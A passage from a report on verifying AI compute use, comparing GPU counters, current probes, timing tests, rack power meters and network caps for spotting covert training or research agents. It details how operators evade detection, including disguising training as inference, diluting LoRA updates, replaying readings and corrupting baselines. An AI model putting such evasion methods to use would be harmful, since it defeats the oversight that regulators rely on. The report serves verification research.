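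They cut each run into overlapping windows, 30 seconds long for the main results, and calculated 166 features from the readings in each window. Most of these (117) are ordinary statistics, such as the average, spread and percentiles of each of the nine readings. Others describe change over time. Autocorrelation, for example, measures how closely the power draw resembles its level 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. It is high when the chip repeats a cycle of that length. Other features measure how fast memory use grows and how much of the window the chip spends idle.

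A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the spread of the power draw exceeds some value. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the labeled windows and can use only a random subset of the features at each test, so the trees make different mistakes, and combining their outputs gives an estimated probability that the window contains training. The verifier sets the probability threshold for raising a flag. Combinations of features evidently matter, because logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8% accuracy on the same data, compared with 98.2% for the forest.

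For deployment, Rahman and Tajdari use one forest with all the features to decide whether the work involves an AI model. If it does, a second forest decides between training and inference from the shape and rhythm of the readings, without their absolute levels. Leaving out the levels keeps the classifier from memorizing particular models and chips, and makes it harder to fool by imitating a typical level of power or memory use.

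Rahman and Tajdari kept all windows from a run together when they divided the data, so they tested the classifier only on runs it had not seen. Windows from the same run look alike, and a classifier that had seen one could recognize another without having learned to recognize training in general. For disguised training they used a harder test. They grouped the disguises into 20 families, trained the classifier on 19 of them together with the ordinary workloads, and tested it on the one left out. This matches the situation a verifier faces when an operator invents a new disguise.

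### How well the counters reveal training

Across the whole collection, the classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others, which would cause regular false alarms on a large fleet. Shortening the windows to 5 seconds lowered accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A 5-second window holds only five readings, too few to show much rhythm, so the classifier probably relies heavily on levels and simple variation when it has them.

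Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2% as a baseline without evasion, but it must include disguised training, because it covers 1,396 runs and only 983 were undisguised. On undisguised runs alone, the classifier was right about every new run when it had seen data from all nine GPU models. Its accuracy was never below 99% on a GPU model left out of its training data, and it averaged 97.6% when a whole workload was left out. All of these figures are for distinguishing training from inference or other computing, and none concerns agents.

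The average for disguise families held out of training was lower, at 92.2%, or 95.2% without the disguises designed by an evader who knew the classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly give 98.2%, the figure for the whole collection, as the average for held-out disguises. The table shows Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates for each class of disguise, as a range from the hardest case to the easiest.

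| Class of disguise | Detected by a classifier trained on undisguised work only | Detected by a classifier trained on other disguises but not this one |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory, or imitating non-AI programs | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Passing training off as inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combinations of these on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
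| Spreading disguised training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
| Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not measured | 43–87% |

Experience with one disguise greatly helped the classifier detect others. The figures in the last row are averages for just two families, so they need cautious reading. One family, with eight variants, trained the full model and was detected 87% of the time on average. The other, with three variants, used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. Its updates are small and leave little trace, and the classifier recognized 43% of this training. Three variants are too few to predict with much confidence how a fourth would fare. Before this round, the informed evaders had escaped the classifier up to 94% of the time.

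Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage, because every disguise that mixes in other work or idle time slows training to a degree they consider unviable for frontier models. They leave to future work how much efficiency an informed attacker would lose by evading detection. Their attackers used only PyTorch, a standard software framework, so the results do not cover an operator who writes custom low-level programs for the chip. The results also do not cover chips from other makers, such as the tensor processing units on which Google runs its own models.

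The strongest results come from tests on several GPUs. Chips that train one model together constantly exchange results, and this shows up in each chip's readings even when no single chip looks busy. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs in one machine, which they acknowledge is tiny for frontier training. But it's about the right scale for research agents, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalog needed no more hardware than that.

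On average, 6.2% of disguised single-GPU training escaped detection, excluding informed attackers. Rahman and Tajdari call the single-GPU case "much less important", which is reasonable if the aim is to stop someone from secretly training a frontier model. It matters more for detecting automated research, because a research program can consist of thousands of single-GPU experiments. Still, a verifier looking for a whole program rather than one particular experiment can tolerate missing a few percent. The greater difficulty is that an experiment may only test an existing model, which is inference, and that customers also train models.

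### Whether energy gives training away

Rahman and Tajdari expect energy-based features to become more important as evaders learn to defeat the others, because training on a token takes about three times as much energy as reading it.

The ratio is per token, but the counters do not count tokens. If reading a token takes e joules, then training on N tokens takes 3eN joules, the same as reading 3N tokens. A verifier who measures only energy therefore cannot tell a chip that trained on a million tokens from one that read three million for customers. The verifier needs the token count from another source, such as the operator's billing records, and an operator with training to hide has a reason to overstate the count.

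The energy per token, e, also varies. It differs between reading a prompt and generating an answer, and it changes with batch size. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models power as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of arithmetic operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is all other power, such as idle power and cooling. The value of r depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where they sit in memory, and the supply voltage. The operator controls all of these and a power meter measures none of them, so the same reading can come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little. In the paper's worst case for NVIDIA's A100 GPU, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work amounting to 1.16 times everything the machine could have done in its declared number format. The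 figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster format.

The energy argument therefore shows only that energy used for hidden training can't also be used to serve customers. An operator with idle chips can spare that energy. One without them has to serve fewer tokens than it claims, which is evidence only if somebody checks the claim. The classifier's success gives the argument little support either, because the stage that separates training from inference in the deployed version ignores absolute power. Rahman and Tajdari also point to measurements in Microsoft's Azure cloud, where inference drew less power than training. Those measurements reflect ordinary operation, and an operator with something to hide can run its machines differently.

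The argument fails for research agents even when the verifier knows the token count, because these agents use no more energy per token than customer agents on the same model.

### Agents against chat

Rahman and Tajdari list no agents among their workloads, and they name inference for many users at once as a gap in their tests. This gap also matters for detecting training, because the 3.06% false positive rate comes from laboratory workloads, and a production server with thousands of users may look different.

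That result comes from a check on a simpler way of detecting training, which uses a job's arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and found that 101 of them, or 35.3%, fell in the range typical of training. Reading prompts at high numerical precision had almost exactly the same intensity as training. Generating text is limited by memory speed, and its intensity fell well outside the range, so a workload heavy in reading might show up in the power and memory readings.

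However, the server takes most of an agent's long prompt from the cache, so the agents in Zhu and colleagues' trace made the model process only about 13 new tokens for each one it wrote. The short chat in the earlier example would need between a third of a token and 5, depending on how much of the conversation the server had kept. The difference is much smaller than the raw ratios of 290 and 5 suggest, and a batch that mixes agents with chat would blur it further. Some operators also run the two stages on separate chips, so each chip shows only one stage and the mix can be seen only from the number of chips doing each.

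PCIe traffic might be a better clue. When an agent waits for a tool, the server may move the agent's attention cache to the host computer's memory to make room, then fetch it back when the result arrives. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token. The median agent step in Zhu and colleagues' trace had about 119,000 cached tokens, or about 39 gigabytes, while the 3,200 tokens of the short chat would take about one gigabyte. Moving 39 gigabytes would take most of a second on a fast PCIe link, long enough for a counter read once a second to detect many such transfers. This is a calculation, not a measurement, and it assumes that the operator moves caches to host memory rather than keeping them on the GPU or discarding them and processing the text again.

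The sandbox where an agent runs its commands would leave almost no trace in these counters, because it mostly uses CPUs. Rahman and Tajdari found a similar gap when they measured a desktop computer's total power draw with a meter. Some disguised training jobs kept the CPU so busy that the computer drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU's counters showed, compared with 68 to 80 watts more for ordinary AI and scientific work.

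### What more detailed counters add

GPUs contain many more counters than NVML exposes. WAVE, a system that Xu and colleagues presented in 2026, reads 24 of them for each kernel (a small program that the chip runs, such as a single matrix multiplication). According to Rahman and Tajdari, it tells families of inference workloads apart with 87–93% accuracy. The public code, sept-usc's *Wave* on GitHub, describes a different task, checking claims about a model's size.

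The size check works because the number of calculations and the number of bytes loaded in each matrix multiplication depend on the model's dimensions. A program collects the counters while the model runs one reading step and one generation step, then searches for any model smaller than the claimed minimum that could have produced the same readings. If it finds one, the claim may be false. A cloud customer could use this to check that they are getting the large model they pay for. Searching for larger models instead tests whether a model exceeds a permitted size. The tests use claims that are 25% above or below the true size, on three types of GPU.

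Identifying a model's family or size doesn't separate agents from chat, because both often use the same model. A size check would be more useful for enforcing a list of approved models, the option Scher describes. But it would miss the "helpful-only" versions that companies give their own staff, since retraining a model to refuse less doesn't normally change its dimensions.

The detailed counters show the structure of the computation much more closely than NVML does, and a researcher could try them on agent traffic, but collecting them greatly slows the job. WAVE collects them with Nsight Compute, a tool for debugging GPU programs, and Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200–5,300%, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. A token that takes 30 milliseconds would instead take between 0.4 and 1.6 seconds, which no customer would accept. A verifier could therefore only profile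 short samples, and the operator would know when it was happening.

New hardware might reduce the overhead of reading counters. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes giving each of a GPU's processor clusters its own unit for collecting counters, with a validator on the chip that compares the values with a stored profile of normal execution. The design is meant to protect GPU programs from interference. To use it on agents, a verifier would first have to establish what a normal agent session looks like. Research agents would still be hard to distinguish, because their sessions are normal agent sessions.

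None of these experiments compares research agents with customer agents, and there is little reason to expect that counters on the inference chips alone could tell them apart.

### Calibrating on the monitored site

A classifier that works in a laboratory may misclassify workloads in a data center with different chips, software and customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose calibrating it on labeled data from the monitored site. The verifier records the counters while the site runs workloads of known type, trains or adjusts the classifier on those recordings, and sets the flagging threshold based on the false positives that occur there.

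Rahman and Tajdari tested whether this is necessary. A classifier trained on one consumer GPU often did worse than chance on data center chips, but one trained on a single data center GPU scored above 90% on other data center models. A classifier trained on eight of the nine GPU models did nearly perfectly on the ninth, and they conclude that a regulator with varied data could use one classifier everywhere. That holds for differences in hardware, but they ran the same kinds of workload on each chip. Their test therefore doesn't show how the classifier would handle unfamiliar serving software or customer mixes, which differ more between companies than the chips do.

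Calibration also needs a lot of data. If a classifier raises no false alarms in n independent windows of permitted work, the verifier can be 95% confident only that its true false positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 windows, or 25 hours on one chip at 30 seconds each. Neighboring windows are not independent, so the real requirement is higher. If the operator changes its serving software or starts offering a new model, the verifier has to repeat at least part of the calibration.

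The larger weakness is that the operator can influence the data. Kimpson, whose monitor learns only from recordings of permitted work, warns that incomplete or corrupt recordings can undermine verification. The monitor will flag legitimate workloads that the recordings omit, and it will learn to accept prohibited work that the operator labels as permitted. A verifier can reduce the risk by bringing its own programs, watching them run, and comparing the site's recordings with those from other sites.

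This works for telling training from inference, where the verifier can run both and be certain of the labels. It could also work for telling agents from chat, since the verifier could run a coding agent and a scripted conversation on the operator's servers. A verifier could set up a research agent and a customer agent too, but the label "research" would describe the verifier's own script. The classifier would learn whatever distinguished that script, such as its session length, and apply it to real agents whose purposes only the operator knows.

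### Falsified readings and how to prevent them

Sensors and counters on the GPU produce each reading, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) collects it, the driver and NVML pass it on, and a monitoring program sends it over a network to a verifier. A cloud tenant doesn't control any of these steps. An operator that runs its own machines controls the driver, the monitoring program and the network, and can insert invented or replayed readings at any of those three points.

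An independent power meter would expose crude falsification, such as reporting that a chip was idle while it trained at full power. When Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with the consumption of the whole desktop computer, the two rose and fell almost watt for watt on ordinary workloads, with a typical error of 38 watts. A meter might not expose an operator who replayed readings from permitted work with a similar power draw.

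The secure hardware on which Rahman and Tajdari's results for such an operator depend would have to provide three protections.

The monitoring program has to get the counter values from a source that the operator's software cannot alter, such as a protected area at the boundary of the GPU's firmware. Otherwise, anyone who controls the driver can return forged values.

**Authenticated readings.** The GPU signs each batch of readings with a secret key built into the hardware, so nobody can substitute other readings on the way to the verifier. With a signature alone, the operator could resend old readings, since their signatures are still valid. To prevent this, the verifier sends a new random number with each request, and the GPU must include that number in what it signs.

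**Secure startup of the monitoring software.** The hardware checks that the monitoring program and its classifier are the approved versions before running them. Otherwise the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference, and its false results would still be correctly signed.

The protections depend on one another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the benefit of classification backed by hardware as greater confidence that reports come from the chips the verifier means to monitor. This benefit concerns only where reports come from, so an authentic report from a chip running disguised training is still misleading, and a chip missing from the verifier's list sends no report.

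Kimpson and colleagues write that tamper-resistant read paths and attested monitoring firmware (firmware that can prove which version is running) do not yet exist. Until they do, the detection rates in this section apply only to a tenant whose cloud provider collects the readings, or to an operator that reports them honestly while disguising the work. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looks for signals that remain usable when neither the host computer nor the GPU is trustworthy. The framework uses computations whose timing and memory behavior depend on how busy the chip is, so it needs no trusted firmware or counters from the manufacturer. Kimpson and colleagues object that such probes still run on hardware the operator controls.

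## Measuring power and memory behavior independently of the operator

An operator that controls its own machines can falsify a GPU's counter readings, but it cannot change the current flowing into the chip without changing what the chip does. A verifier can measure that current with its own clamp around the power cable, so the readings never pass through the operator's software. Kimpson and colleagues mention antennas, microphones and thermal cameras as other outside sensors, but leave them to future work.

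Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson both used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that closes around a cable without touching the conductor. When the current changes, its changing magnetic field induces a voltage in the coil, and the probe's electronics turn that voltage into a record of how the current rose and fell. A steady current induces no voltage, so the coil cannot measure the absolute level of current, and a verifier cannot use it to add up energy consumption. The coil also misses the current that the GPU draws through its PCIe slot.

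### Why training shows up in the current

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second traces on a single NVIDIA H200, sampling ten million times a second. They ran 17 open models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, in four ways: inference, full fine-tuning (training that adjusts all the weights of an existing model), LoRA, and gradient accumulation, which processes several batches before each update. They recorded each combination ten times, for a total of 680 traces. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting, signal processing and an idle chip.

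Their classifier is a two-stage random forest, like Rahman and Tajdari's, but its 30 features mostly describe how strongly the current varies at different frequencies. On models it had not seen, it correctly classified 97% of traces as training, inference or non-AI, while always guessing "training" would have scored 55%. Nearly all the useful variation lies below 20,000 cycles a second, so the probe does not need to be especially fast, and accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples a second.

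The optimizer update stands out from the other training phases because the chip does little arithmetic for each byte it loads from memory. Most of the models trained on batches of eight 512-token passages, so in the forward pass the chip multiplies each weight it loads by data from all 4,096 tokens. In the update, the chip loads the weight, its gradient and usually some running averages, does a handful of operations, and writes the result back. The arithmetic circuits spend most of the update waiting for memory, so the current dips at every training step.

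Inference has no such step, whoever requested the output. The probe can therefore detect an experiment in which a research agent trains a model, but not the agent's own reasoning, which leaves no corresponding mark.

Even for training, the 97% comes from a limited test. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference traces cover only prompt reading, at the same batch size as training, and not text generation. Memory speed limits text generation as well as the optimizer update, so a classifier might in principle confuse the two. In Kimpson's later tests on the same type of GPU, a replica of the classifier raised no false alarms on text generation but flagged every window of prompt reading as training. Of the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published, the one trained on disguises also flagged all of the prompt reading. The other flagged only 2.4% of it, but missed every window of a training run that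 shared the chip with inference.

Kimpson used one small model with 168 million weights, and the recording equipment's settings varied, so the comparison does not rank the classifiers fairly. It does show that a classifier can fail on ordinary work it has not seen. Agents make a model read far more new text than they make it write, so if a classifier mistakes reading for training, most of its false alarms will involve agents, including customers' agents.

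### What disguises cost the operator

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces in which they tried to make training look like inference. The table gives detection rates as 95% intervals across the 17 models. The last column gives the loss of training speed relative to full fine-tuning, which they report for four of the models.

| Class of disguise | Detection, classifier trained on ordinary work only | Detection, classifier also trained on the other disguises | Training speed lost |
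|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking up the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Diluting training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| Diluting LoRA with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |
| Diluting LoRA with inference, extra rule added | 90–100% | 98–100% | 34–69% |

Diluted LoRA was the hardest to detect because its update takes up only about 1% of the recording and barely affects features calculated over five seconds. The extra rule looks for the update directly, as a brief, deep dip made up mostly of slow variation. The rule improves detection, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed it with this disguise in view, so the 98% is weaker evidence than the 48–88% of how well detection would work on an unfamiliar disguise. They also set the rule's threshold so that it would raise no false alarms on their own recordings, so their results don't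 show how many it would raise on others.

The loss of speed would deter someone training a frontier model, since losing half the speed doubles the length of a run that already takes months. It matters much less to a research agent running small experiments. The Transformer experiments in Barnett's catalog would have taken eight H100s under an hour and a half at full speed, and less than five hours even with a 69% loss. LoRA's drawback for the evader is that it leaves the original model frozen, which makes it a poor fit for experiments on pretraining, the source of all 36 innovations in the catalog. An agent studying how to fine-tune existing models could use it more easily.

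### Comparing the current with declared work

A verifier can also skip the examples of training and record only permitted workloads. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector measure the power draw of some chips while reviewing the code to confirm that they are running approved inference. Afterwards, the inspector would check only that the power draw stayed close to this baseline.

Kimpson tested such a monitor on 23.4 hours of recordings. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training under five classes of disguise. In one day's recording, it detected all 188 episodes of training inserted into inference, typically three seconds after they began. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the data are compatible with up to about six false alarms an hour on a server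 that is generating text. Even one false alarm per 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 GPUs.

An operator can easily corrupt the baseline. In Kimpson's test, including a minute and a half of training in the recordings that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of covert training, and the monitor's output showed no sign of a problem. Baselines also become less reliable over time, and one recorded in a single short session flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Kimpson concludes that the verifier has to witness the recording, spread it over several sessions, and test the monitor by deliberately running some training.

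The deliberate test has to resemble the work that the verifier fears, because ordinary training on its own still triggered the monitor when it could no longer detect the covert run. No such test is possible for research agents, since the baseline already permits everything they do on the inference chips. Even on chips declared inference-only, where a training experiment should trigger the monitor, an alarm would mean only that the chip had done something undeclared. Non-AI programs also triggered it, as did a run that computed training updates and discarded them.

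### Timing the chip's answers

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, by Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, describes a method that needs no sensor. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with other work. The puzzles include a search that uses many parallel threads, a chain of calculations that has to run in order, and large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as AI models. Running language models at the same time delayed the answers on two types of NVIDIA GPU, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

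Another test checks whether the chip's memory is free. The verifier loads 60 gigabytes of random data into an H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, and then requests a calculation that requires reading the data at unpredictable moments. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late. When a model with 72 billion weights ran on the same chip, it pushed part of the data out and the delay appeared.

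These tests do not separate training from inference, and the workloads running alongside them were language models doing inference. The paper gives no false positive or false negative rates and leaves the choice of thresholds to later work. The tests might help a verifier confirm that chips declared idle are idle, but the verifier can't be sure which chip answered. The design accepts an answer from any GPU of the same model, so an operator could use a spare one.

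The memory test could in theory make a chip less suitable for agents, whose attention caches are much larger than those of short chats. If the test reserved 60 gigabytes, the 39-gigabyte cache of a typical agent step on Llama 3.1 70B would not fit in the remaining memory. But operators spread large models and their caches over several GPUs, and reserving memory on all of them would hinder customers' agents as much as research agents.

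### Agents at rack level

One meter per rack would be much cheaper than a probe on every GPU, if it could detect agents' pauses and long prompts. The pauses are obvious when a single agent has a machine to itself. In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent through 50 programming tasks, one at a time, on a server with two GPUs. Together the GPUs drew about 800 watts while the model ran and about 150 watts while a tool ran.

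*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) expresses the energy of such a run as a formula:

E = P_idle × T + ΔP_dec × t_dec + ΔP_pre × t_pre

T is the length of the run, t_dec and t_pre are the times spent generating text and reading prompts, and each ΔP is the power above idle during the corresponding phase. The power level during generation depends on the model and device, not the task. A long prompt lengthens t_pre and a slow tool lengthens T, but no term depends on who requested the work.

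Long prompts are harder to detect from power draw than pauses. Luo and colleagues found that later steps of a session used more energy mainly because they took longer, and that average power hardly changed.

In a commercial data center, requests from other sessions fill the pauses. When Luo and colleagues served many separate chat requests on the same server, GPU power leveled off at about 800 watts, and quadrupling the load from 4 to 16 requests a second raised it by about 1%. The whole server averaged nearly the same power with the lone agent (1,406 watts) as with the busiest chat load (1,375 watts). The CPUs, which run the agent's tools, drew 333 and 340 watts, respectively.

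By a rough calculation, the pauses average out quickly as a rack serves more sessions. Suppose it serves N agent sessions, and each needs the model a fraction p of the time, independently of the rest. The number of sessions using the model at once then has a relative standard deviation of about √((1 − p) / (Np)). In Zhu and colleagues' trace, the model's work took 41% of the time between a request and its answer. With p = 0.41, the relative standard deviation is 120% for one session but only about 4% for a thousand. Power would vary even less, because it barely changes with load on a busy server. Research agents all waiting for the same experiment would pause together, which could produce a visible drop, but only if the operator had no other requests to run in the meantime.

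In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) compared coding prompts with conversation prompts on a server with four H100s. The power profiles were similar and depended mostly on how many prompts arrived per second. Power leveled off at about 2.8 kilowatts, below the 3.5-kilowatt rating, once the server was handling 25 prompts a second. The coding prompts were single requests, so the comparison doesn't cover agent sessions that grow over hundreds of steps. The readings came from the chips' own counters, so a verifier would have to repeat them with its own meters.

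Vercellino and colleagues then used the measurements to simulate a year at a one-megawatt inference data center, with demand patterns taken from Microsoft's cloud. The load rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m., but this pattern faded as more of the servers were in use. Peak power was about twice the average when average server use was 40%, and only 1.2 times the average when it was 80%. A flat power curve could therefore come from research agents working through the night or from a service with many customers.

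Training looks easier to detect at this scale, because its chips speed up and slow down together. In the same experiments, the power draw of 16 servers training an image model swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts. An eight-GPU experiment would fill two such servers, perhaps a fifth of a rack, so its swings might be visible on a rack's meter but not on a large facility's. Kimpson also cites simulations in which a detector used a data center's total power to pick out training hidden among declared inference.

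Kimpson and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a power meter could miss work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. This bound combines the conditions most favorable to a cheater, which might not all occur together. However, a schedule they constructed to match the energy of honest work still hid at least 0.41 times that capacity. Their tightest bound, 0.059, requires several concessions from the operator, including letting the verifier repeat the declared work. If the same fraction held for a site with 100,000 GPUs, the operator could still hide more than 700 eight-GPU experiments at once. The bound also would not limit research agents that the operator had declared as customer agents.

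### Getting the probe into the building

Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that an outside probe requires physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring by the regulator. The verifier also has to protect the instrument and its connection from tampering, or the operator could falsify the outside readings too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats analog sensors as one of six possible layers of verification. The sensors are attractive mainly because a verifier could add them to existing chips, whereas secure counters may require new chips. But suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and jointly secured computers to analyze the data still need development.

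Both current-probe experiments used one type of GPU and measured one chip at a time, so nobody knows yet whether a single probe could cover several chips. At Kimpson's sampling rate, each GPU produces about 0.4 megabytes of data a second, or 40 gigabytes a second for 100,000 GPUs, which is a strong reason to analyze the data on site. Putting probes on only a sample of the chips would save money but would also show the operator which chips were unwatched. The verifier could avoid revealing this by equipping every server and keeping secret which readings it examined.

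A cloud provider could install probes on its own machines without anyone's permission, but it needs them less because its tenants can't alter the counters. An independent signal matters most when the operator is a state with full control of its hardware, and such a state can refuse to let the verifier in.

### Signals that give away the text

Operators also have a legitimate reason to refuse. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical emissions to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. Some signals from inside a model reveal much of the text it is processing.

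Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. Knowing only which experts the model had chosen, they recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. They assumed that an observer already has the complete record of those choices. They did not extract it with a physical probe, though they consider power or electromagnetic measurements a plausible source. They tested one model with 20 billion weights and did not establish how well the approach works on long passages. A probe measuring electrical current on a commercial server would also pick up dozens of conversations at once.

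If a probe could recover text, it could help answer the question that other hardware signals leave open, at least where the text shows what the work is for, which it might not for the two matrix routines. But a verifier who could read the research prompts could also read customers' prompts, including any passwords or trade secrets in them. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend treating expert choices as sensitively as the text. An operator could reasonably demand the same treatment for any recording from which someone might infer those choices.

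Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the sensors thoroughly and restrict what they can do, and that the analysis take place under confidentiality protections. A verifier looking for training could also record far less detail, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when the sampling rate fell from ten million to 38,000 a second. Neither they nor Nuriyev and Kulp measured how much text the slower recording might still reveal, which an operator would want to know before allowing the probe.

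## Watching network traffic

A current probe records so much detail that an operator may worry it could expose customers' text. A meter on a network cable can record much less detail because it only has to count bytes, and one meter can cover a whole rack. The byte count helps identify training, which sends far more data between machines than a conversation does.

### What crosses each network

*DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard NVIDIA design in which eight GPUs share a server and exchange data over fast internal links. Each GPU also has its own network card for reaching GPUs in other servers and racks. Each of these cards runs at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, so the eight together can move 400 gigabytes a second. Another card in each server, running at up to 50 gigabytes a second, connects to a separate storage network that holds datasets, saved models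 and attention caches. Prompts and answers travel over an ordinary network that connects to the internet.

Large training runs put copies of the model on many servers, and after each step the copies combine their gradients, the calculated changes to every weight. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the resulting traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes a weight, each copy sends and receives about 1.3 terabytes per step, or about 130 gigabytes a second in each direction if a step takes 10 seconds. By their estimate, 72 GPUs serving the same model to users need only about 1.4 megabytes a second for prompts and answers, since a token takes about two bytes and the copies don't exchange data with each other.

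But real inference sends more than text. Many operators read prompts on one set of chips and generate answers on another, and must send each attention cache between them. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reports how fast eight GPUs produce that cache. With 32,000-token prompts, the model MiniMax-M2.5 produced 7.5 gigabytes a second, and four models designed to keep smaller caches produced between 0.3 and 1 gigabyte a second. With 1,000-token prompts, which are closer in length to chat prompts, MiniMax-M2.5 produced about a twelfth as much.

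Agents also put load on the storage network. In Wu and colleagues' trace of coding tasks, sessions averaged 157 rounds. The context averaged 32,700 tokens, of which only 429 were new in each round, so the server could take 98.7% of the prompt from its cache. Memory is too small to hold the caches of many long sessions, so servers keep them on disks and fetch them for each round. Wu and colleagues found that speed was limited by this fetching rather than by computation. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (2026) reports 0.79 gigabytes of cache traffic per prompt in a test with prompts of about 15,000 to 18,000 tokens, and estimates about 2 gigabytes a second for six copies of a model.

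Agents also send longer text. At about 4.5 characters a token, the median step in Zhu and colleagues' trace sends about half a megabyte of history to the model, while the last exchange of the short chat in the earlier example would send about 15 kilobytes.

| Workload | Between servers and racks | Prompts and answers | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 | About 130 GB a second each way per copy (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, estimate) | Almost none | Training data in, saved models out, sometimes terabytes at once (Wu and colleagues) |
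| Customer chat | 0.1–0.9 GB a second per eight GPUs, if separate chips read and generate (*Prefill-as-a-Service*, 1,000-token prompts) | Up to about 15 KB per exchange | Expected: little |
| Customer agents and research agents | 0.3–7.5 GB a second on the same basis (*Prefill-as-a-Service*, 32,000-token prompts) | About 0.5 MB per step | About 0.8 GB of cache per prompt (*When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU*) |
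| Rollouts | Expected: like agents | Expected: like agents | Like agents, plus new weights at each update |

Customer agents and research agents share a row because no published measurement distinguishes their traffic, and nothing about how they work suggests it would differ.

### Capping what leaves a rack

If training needs much more bandwidth than text, a verifier could limit each rack's connection to a rate that permits text but not gradients. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues to give small groups of chips fast connections to each other but slow connections to other chips. Scher and Thiergart later used theoretical calculations to suggest tentative limits.

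Suppose each rack is limited to 10 megabytes a second, and a developer wants to train a model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, a full update is a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send. A single uncapped server could send it over its eight network cards in 2.5 seconds. Training needs at least thousands of steps, and even a thousand steps with a full update at each would take more than three years.

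The text of conversations would fit under the same limit. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* divides Google's reported 480 trillion tokens a month among the equivalent of 3 million H100s, which gives about 20 kilobytes of input a second for a rack of 100 chips. This rough estimate is 70 times lower than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 1.4 megabytes, partly because it averages over every chip Google owns, including those that don't serve users, but both figures are below the limit.

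Agents come closer to the limit of 10 megabytes a second. If every step sends about half a megabyte of history, that limit allows about 18 steps a second. By the averages in Zhu and colleagues' trace, a working agent calls the model about every 28 seconds, so a rack could serve roughly 500 working agents before the text alone reached the limit. The operator could avoid this by storing each agent's history in the rack and sending only the new text, about 4 kilobytes a step.

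### A working prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built such a system through the Supervised Program in Alignment Research, under Scher's supervision. They used two servers with two A100 GPUs each and a program that read the network counters every 15 seconds. Two fine-tuning runs, the larger on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Text generation averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, and video generation sent less than image generation because each clip takes long to compute. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would keep the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

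Ordinary inference broke the limit once, when the servers first loaded the model. A verifier could permit rare bursts, or route the weights through a server it trusts and check them there.

The tests also covered DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections. Each server trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps (500 in this test) before the servers merge the results. This cut the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The merges still produced spikes of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm. Under a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second, merging 8 billion weights at two bytes each would take more than four hours.

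This evidence comes from one simple version of low-communication training on four GPUs. Clymer estimates that merging infrequently could cut communication a thousandfold or more, and that compression could cut it a further hundredfold. Clymer also thinks it plausible that training could stay close to frontier efficiency under strict limits. Nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect that future methods might fit under a limit that stops current ones.

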